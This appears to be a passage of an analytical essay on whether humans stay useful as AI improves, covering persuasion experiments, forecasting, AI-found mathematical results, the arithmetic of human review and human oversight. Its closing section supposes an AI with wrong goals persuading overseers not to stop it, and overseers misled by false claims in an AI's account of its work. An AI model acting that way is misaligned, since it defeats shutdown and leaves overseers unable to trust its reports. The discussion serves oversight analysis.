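This advantage can disappear as AI improves. Suppose two doctors and an AI vote on a yes-or-no diagnosis and make independent errors. If each doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the majority is right 83% of the time. If the AI improves to 95%, the majority is right only 89% of the time, and the group would do better to follow the AI even when both doctors disagree with it. Four doctors would all have to disagree with the AI before the group should side with them. Written cases leave out what a doctor may notice by examining a patient.

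Programming and research are harder to study this way, because someone would have to do each long project three times. OpenAI's records show that people still contributed to many of its agents' longer tasks in 2026, but they don't show how much worse the results would have been without human help.

### Persuasion

The strongest recent challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments, with almost 19,000 conversations, that tested leading AI models against several groups of people, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

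AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, on a 0-to-100 scale. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They were still 4.1 points behind afterward. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

The AI outperformed the coached debaters mainly because it was faster. Its average reply was 294 words long and took less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the coached debaters tied with it. This counts against the argument that speed rarely matters, since few people would have grouped conversation with chess.

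But the experiments don't test people acting with AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written text. A canvasser who could paste in the AI's replies would presumably have done about as well as the AI while contributing little.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. People often give willingly because they care about the cause, so a donation isn't necessarily against the donor's interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus for that reason. Persuading someone to give away £1 is also much easier than persuading them to hand over their savings.

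AI has therefore overtaken trained people at persuasion by text, but the narrower prediction about self-interest remains open. It may stay that way for some time, because a direct test would mean persuading people to harm themselves. A test would also need an agreed definition of self-interest beforehand. Otherwise, the prediction's defenders could explain any successful persuasion by saying that the person must have wanted to do it.

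An AI can also be persuasive without having much influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

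The covert effect was smaller partly because the chatbot never mentioned the policy to 40% of the people in that group. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it averaged only about 0.06 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks evidently persuaded people much less than a sustained argument did. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is evidence about how much a persuasive AI can achieve in daily life, but it included no human persuaders, so it did not test whether people could do better.

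The effects of open persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Forecasting and mathematics

The persuasion experiments aren't evidence for or against the forecasting prediction, which depends on irreducible error. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose everything anyone could know about an election gives a candidate a 70% chance. A perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect a score of 0.21. Someone who says 60% can expect 0.22, so almost all of that person's error comes from chance.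 It would take about 340 independent questions like this one to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence.

But the limit depends on what a forecaster knows. With access to a party's private polls, a forecaster might be able to predict the same election with 90% confidence, which would lower the best expected score to 0.09. An AI that read every local newspaper in a country might lower the limit in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore holds only if trained people are close to the limit that AI could reach, not just the one people face now. They also admit that they have not settled how much to allow for known human weaknesses, such as stating the wrong degree of confidence. A fair test would ask an AI, trained forecasters, and forecasters using AI hundreds of questions before anyone knew the answers.

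Mathematics fits the first prediction badly. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to check.

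In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). A computer-checkable version of the proof was ready the next day.

People posed all three problems, checked the first proof, and could easily check the counterexample. Software could check the third result. AI did the hardest step, finding the answer, in the two OpenAI results, and Fable did at least a large part of it in the other. But these are all cases where AI succeeded, and people may still add more on problems where it gets stuck.

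### When a person improves the result

A person who reviews an AI's work helps only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 answers, corrects 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes 3% of the right ones.

| AI's accuracy alone | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 21 | 79.9% |
| 90% | 40 | 27 | 91.3% |
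| 99% | 4 | 30 | 96.4% |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row but makes the best AI's results worse, because that AI makes few mistakes to catch and the reviewer changes some of its many right answers to wrong ones. The reviewer would improve the results only by doing this to fewer than about 0.4% of the right answers. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, calls a much weaker human partner an "asymmetric error channel" for this reason.

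A person reviewing an AI's work doesn't have to be better than the AI overall, as long as they can recognise its mistakes. For example, a reviewer can easily improve the results of an AI that is nearly always right but occasionally confuses two patients with the same name. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can find the mistakes instead of a person.

Waiting for a person also slows the work. Suppose an AI decides 5,000 cases a day and a person can review 50. Reviewing them all would make the work take 100 times as long. If the person checks a random 1% instead, and the AI gets 2% of cases wrong, the day's sample has a 64% chance of including at least one mistake. That is often enough to reveal a general problem, but nearly all the individual mistakes will get through.

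People also help when they know something the AI doesn't. A nurse may know that a patient has stopped taking pills that the records still list as current. This advantage can last however capable the AI becomes, but it ends once someone records the information. Narayanan and Kapoor think knowledge of what people want will be particularly important, because describing a task precisely is a surprisingly large part of getting it done. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying tasks and overseeing AI.

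Chess provides some support for the idea that people using AI can match AI working alone. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, once players had strong programs, skill at ordinary chess predicted success less well, and skill at choosing and adjusting programs became more important. But a program can now choose between programs too, so new human roles may not last.

### Falling behind in skill and losing authority

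People can fall behind AI at a task and still have authority over how the AI is used. No one can beat the best chess programs, but people still organise the tournaments and write the rules. In 2023, for example, the correspondence chess federation considered a new tiebreak rule because winning had become so difficult.

People can also lose authority while they still have the skill. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, either people will approve decisions without checking them or a less careful competitor will win. Besides monitoring, they suggest regular audits and systems that refer uncertain or risky cases to a person. These methods take far less of people's time than approving every decision, but someone still has to understand the reports and be willing to act on them.

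Persuasion is an unusual skill because people could lose their authority by falling behind in it. An AI with the wrong goals might talk its overseers out of stopping it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will be easier to control if it doesn't become superhuman at persuasion. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners were about as likely to think their partner had lied or made things up whether few or many of the partner's claims were false. An overseer with a clear legal right to switch off an AI could have the same trouble spotting false claims if they relied on the AI's own account of its work.
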